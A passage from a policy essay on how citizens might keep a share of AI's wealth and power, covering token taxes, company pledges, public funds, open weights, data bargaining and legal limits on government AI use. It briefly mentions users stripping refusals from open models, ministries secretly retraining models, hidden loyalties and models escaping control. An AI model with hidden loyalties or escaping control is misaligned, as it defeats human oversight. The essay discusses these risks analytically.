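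Revenue from even a perfect token tax would go to the government, which would decide how much to give citizens. Irwin and colleagues compare a state funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil, and conclude that countries should enact the tax before their governments lose interest in their citizens. But enacting it early wouldn't stop a later government from spending the money elsewhere.

### What AI companies have promised and proposed

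In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. That would be over $1 trillion a year, more than any company has ever earned, so signing would cost a company very little now.

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, before it had any profits to share, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, of which the nonprofit got about 26%. This stake is very valuable, but if OpenAI makes the vast profits that the cap was meant for, the nonprofit will receive about a quarter of them instead of nearly all.

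OpenAI published a set of policy ideas on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The company wants a public wealth fund that invests in AI companies and other firms and pays the returns to citizens, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. OpenAI doesn't say who should put money into the fund. It also suggests higher taxes on the largest capital gains, taxes related to automated labour, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop them.

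Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes a more specific idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed elsewhere, which is to tax large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay this tax and the fund kept them all, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰) and half after about 27. It would therefore take a generation for citizens to own a large part of the AI industry.

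Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies or capital gains to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that he also wants tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. Anthropic has pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic impact, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). That is less than 1% of its annualised revenue as of March.

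Both companies stand to benefit from these ideas. Voters who expect a share of AI's profits are less likely to demand that governments slow it down, and a capital gains tax would fall on investors rather than on the companies' sales. Gardels thinks OpenAI's proposals still deserve attention because politicians have offered so little. That seems fair, but the proposals give no amounts or dates, so they commit nobody to anything. When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes and public ownership that members of Congress had proposed, neither answered.

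### Public funds and basic income

Alaska shares its oil wealth with residents through a public fund. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund, and politicians may spend only the fund's earnings. Nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend since 1982. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that the fund now holds $91 billion. That is more than $120,000 for each Alaskan.

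The dividend doesn't seem to have stopped people from working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before 1982. The dividend had no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think some people worked less, but Alaskans' extra spending created jobs for others.

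Larger payments may have more effect. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports on a trial that Altman helped to fund, in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. A small drop in working hours would matter much less in an economy where machines did most of the work.

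Alaska's politicians have changed the dividend a great deal. A state law set it by formula, at about half of the fund's average earnings, and in 1999 more than 80% of voters opposed spending those earnings on the government. But after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which cut the payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete for money in the budget like other state spending. The fund now helps pay for the ordinary budget, and Schena reports that the dividend fell from over $3,200 in 2022, an election year with high oil prices, to $1,200 in 2026.

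The savings that the constitution protected are still there, but the government cut the payment, which only an ordinary law protected, when it needed cash. It did this even though almost every adult who lost money could vote. People with less political influence could expect worse treatment, so a public AI fund should have both its savings and its payments written into a constitution.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make the largest AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay everyone about $1,000 a year (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). The government would also get votes and board seats, though companies or shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes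 in Private AI Firms*, 2026). About seven in ten Americans supported the idea in a survey that Schena cites. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, and Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no sign that it would pass soon.

The $7 trillion figure looks optimistic. Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the companies that would pay, and a half stake in them would be worth that much only if they were worth $14 trillion together. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Public Warning*. AI companies also tend to reinvest their money instead of paying dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares every year to pay citizens, which would reduce its voting power.

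President Trump prefers voluntary stakes. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and points out that the government would then gain financially when the company grew. OpenAI could donate shares to start a fund, according to reports in American Action Forum's *AI brought to you by the feds*. The proposals differ enormously in size:

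| Proposal | Total | For each American |
|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion | $0.9 billion a year | about $3 a year |
| 2% stake in a $3 trillion company | $60 billion once | about $176 once |
| 5% a year from a $7 trillion fund | $350 billion a year | about $1,030 a year |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for adults | about $3.2 trillion a year | $12,000 a year for each adult |

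The basic income in the last row would cost nearly two-thirds of what the US government collected in 2024, so it would require much higher taxes or a much larger economy. The other payments are too small to live on. Buying shares with public money would also be difficult. Norway filled its fund with oil revenue it didn't need to spend, but the US government runs a deficit and would have to borrow, as economists warn in Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*.

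Another proposal would give AI shares directly to individuals. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials discussed putting them into "Trump Accounts", savings accounts for children. Courts would probably protect these shares as private property, which makes them harder to take back than a dividend in the state budget. But owners can sell their shares. After Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many people sold theirs cheaply, while a few businessmen ended up with the most valuable companies.

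People who own shares or receive a basic income would still depend on whoever could stop the payments, which is domination in Pettit's sense. Some proposals therefore aim to share control as well as money.

### Public computing, competition and open models

A government can build its own computing power and let universities, hospitals and small companies use it. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. OpenAI was using roughly 300 times as much computing power at the end of that year. The European Union has announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. All five together would probably have less computing power than OpenAI was using in 2025.

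Public computing can be useful without matching the capacity of the leading AI companies. Even a few thousand chips could keep essential services running if a foreign supplier cut a country off. But the government could also cut off service, so an opposition newspaper would be unwise to rely on public chips unless an independent body decided who could use them.

Competition law can help by giving customers alternatives. The US government sued Google over its search business in 2020, and a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. In 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed. ChatGPT launched and gained hundreds of millions of users during the case, so a remedy that takes five years may address a market that no longer exists.

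The breakup of a company doesn't always last either. The US government split the telephone company AT&T in 1984, creating seven regional companies. By the end of 2006, four of the seven and what remained of AT&T had merged back into one company with regulators' approval.

Governments can also require interoperability, meaning that one company's systems must work with another's. European rules that took effect in September 2025 require cloud companies to help customers move to a rival, and will ban switching fees from January 2027. These rules make a customer's threat to leave more credible, but they do not help workers replaced by AI.

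Publishing a model's weights comes closest to giving people something nobody can take back. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor a government can delete every copy. But the developer can keep its next model closed, and people still need chips to run the old one. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that open weights give the public access to a company's product but no share in owning or running the company.

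Open weights are dangerous because their release is permanent. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a closed model can fix it for everyone, but it can't recall or repair copies of an open model on other people's machines. Skilled users can also remove an open model's refusals and use the model to plan cyberattacks or get help with weapons.

In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter in favour of open-weight models, and more than 270 had signed by early August. Nvidia has an obvious interest, since it sells the chips on which people would run these models. The signatories' argument for competition is still a good one for models that do ordinary office work. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone create a pandemic, because the harm from one bad release could outweigh the benefits of years of competition. Before publishing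 a model, developers should test it for such abilities, both with its safeguards in place and after testers have tried to remove them.

### Bargaining over data

People who produce data could refuse to supply it until AI companies agree to better terms. One person's refusal achieves little, because other people's data reveals much of the same information. Vincent and colleagues therefore want journalists, researchers, artists and others to form joint ventures that negotiate for all their members. The ventures would bargain over payment, what companies may use the data for, and what companies must disclose. They would also have to close off other ways of getting the data, since a company has no reason to negotiate for articles it can copy for free.

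The main legal obstacle is competition law. When rival sellers agree on a price, American law normally treats them as a cartel. Employees' unions have an exemption, but publishers and freelance writers generally don't. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to create a "safe harbour", rules that guarantee legal protection to groups that bargain over data. US states might be able to protect some groups as well. The exemption would need limits, because cartels of workers can also harm markets, as Vincent and colleagues acknowledge.

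Copyright law may also weaken groups' bargaining power. In the *Bartz* case, a judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought. If other courts agree, an AI company could buy one copy of each book and train on it even if the author refused to sell a licence. Groups would then have to bargain mainly over material that isn't on sale, such as medical records or news that hasn't been published yet.

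Prewitt thinks they should aim for exactly this. He imagines a public hospital system where patients' records go to a trusted organisation that acts for all the patients. The organisation lets nobody copy the records, but uses them to train a medical model and shares the profits with the country. Like a union, it would sometimes have to overrule individual members. Prewitt admits there are few successful examples, and doesn't expect such data to be essential for the best general models.

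Deals between news publishers and technology companies show that publishers' bargaining power depends on how much the companies need news. Australia passed a law in 2021 that pushed Google and Meta to pay for news and allowed publishers to bargain together. Both companies signed deals, but Meta announced in 2024 that it wouldn't renew them. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta could do without news more easily than a search engine could. AI companies that answer questions about current events are more like Google, so publishers who sell them access year by year have a reasonable chance of lasting payments.

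### Limits on how governments and companies use AI

Money and data rights wouldn't protect citizens from a government that used AI to spy on them or arrest them. A law could make some of the safeguards against AI-enabled coups compulsory by requiring AI systems in the army, police and ministries to refuse any order that would be illegal for a human official to carry out. OpenAI's policy paper supports checks for hidden loyalties, and also recommends settling when the public may see records of how agencies use AI. These records could be a real improvement, because an AI system can log every order it receives, whereas a minister can give an illegal order in person without leaving a trace.

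But anyone who can retrain a model can usually remove its refusals, and a ministry with its own copy could do this in secret. Refusals would be harder to remove if any change to the model required approval from several institutions, such as a court and a committee that included opposition politicians, and if each could inspect the system independently. A rule that one person can rewrite offers little protection. For example, the Pentagon requires people to exercise appropriate judgement over autonomous weapons, but this is a departmental directive, which the department can change without asking Congress.

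Surveillance laws have gaps. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location from a phone company. Agencies can still buy much of the same information from data brokers. The House of Representatives passed a bill to prevent this in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The European Union has banned most live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025, but the ban has exceptions for serious crimes and doesn't cover national security.

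Stopping a government from collecting data is safer than limiting how it uses data it already has, because a later government can repeal a privacy law but can't search records that were never made. Before the Second World War, the Dutch authorities recorded people's religion in population registers. After the German invasion in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews.

Outside auditors could detect some abuses if they don't depend on the companies they check. The White House accord leaves audits voluntary. A draft bill by Anthropic, which leaked in autumn 2026, would go further by letting the government ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the government could do this only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously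 injuring at least 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped control. The evaluators might depend on AI companies for their salaries.

These conditions would leave out the dangers that matter most for the balance of power. A model secretly loyal to a company's chief executive, or one that helped a president spy on judges, probably wouldn't qualify. The bill would also override some state laws. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill's federal standard is too weak to justify this. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft leaves states a role in areas such as child protection, and that the company would revise the section on state law.

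In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a broader system of checks and balances among citizens, the state, companies and AI systems. They count some AI systems as a separate power because these systems make important decisions with little human involvement. This could help lawmakers notice gaps in laws that assume a human made every decision. But it could leave owners with too little liability if courts started to treat a system's decisions as its own.

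### Whether to settle terms early

If citizens are going to lose leverage, they should try to secure good terms while they still have it. In the earlier bargaining example, a worker whose share was about to fall from 50 units to 10 would do better to sign a lasting agreement before the machines arrived. Hollywood's screenwriters did something like this in 2023. After a 148-day strike, the studios, which still needed scripts, agreed not to treat AI-written material as a writer's work or require writers to use AI. But the contract lasted only three years, so the writers had to bargain again in 2026.

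If citizens win a promise because they have bargaining power, the promise may not last once they lose that power. Acting early therefore makes the most sense for terms that are hard to reverse, such as a constitutional right to a dividend or a ban on collecting certain data.

Early rules can also entrench leading companies, because large companies can afford more lawyers and auditors than newcomers can. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the effects of Europe's main privacy law in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect disappeared by the end of the year but lasted among advertising suppliers. This suggests the danger is real but sometimes temporary. Lawmakers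 can reduce it by exempting small companies, as Irwin and colleagues propose for the token tax.

Rules can also give too much power to the state. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a new federal department that would have to approve advanced AI systems before anyone could deploy them. The bill would also ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill little chance in Congress. Such a department could stop a reckless company, but a president could also use it to approve his allies' models and block his critics'. The government's treatment of Anthropic over its Pentagon contract gives this worry some basis in fact.

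Prewitt, who works for the RadicalxChange Foundation, compares open models, state power and collective bargaining over data as ways to spread the power that AI brings. Open models might fall too far behind the best closed ones. A state without leading models may be too weak to resist the companies that own them, but one that controls them may stop answering to its citizens. Collective bargaining works best in specialised fields. He concludes that no single approach is enough, and that governments should use their power mainly to support open models and collective bargaining.

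There is little reason to delay a law that makes police get a warrant before they buy someone's location data, since it costs start-ups nothing and gives officials no new power. An exemption that protects writers who bargain together is also fairly safe, because a legislature can narrow it if they abuse it. A licensing system for AI models needs more care, because whoever controls the licences could become one of the powerful groups that citizens need protection from.
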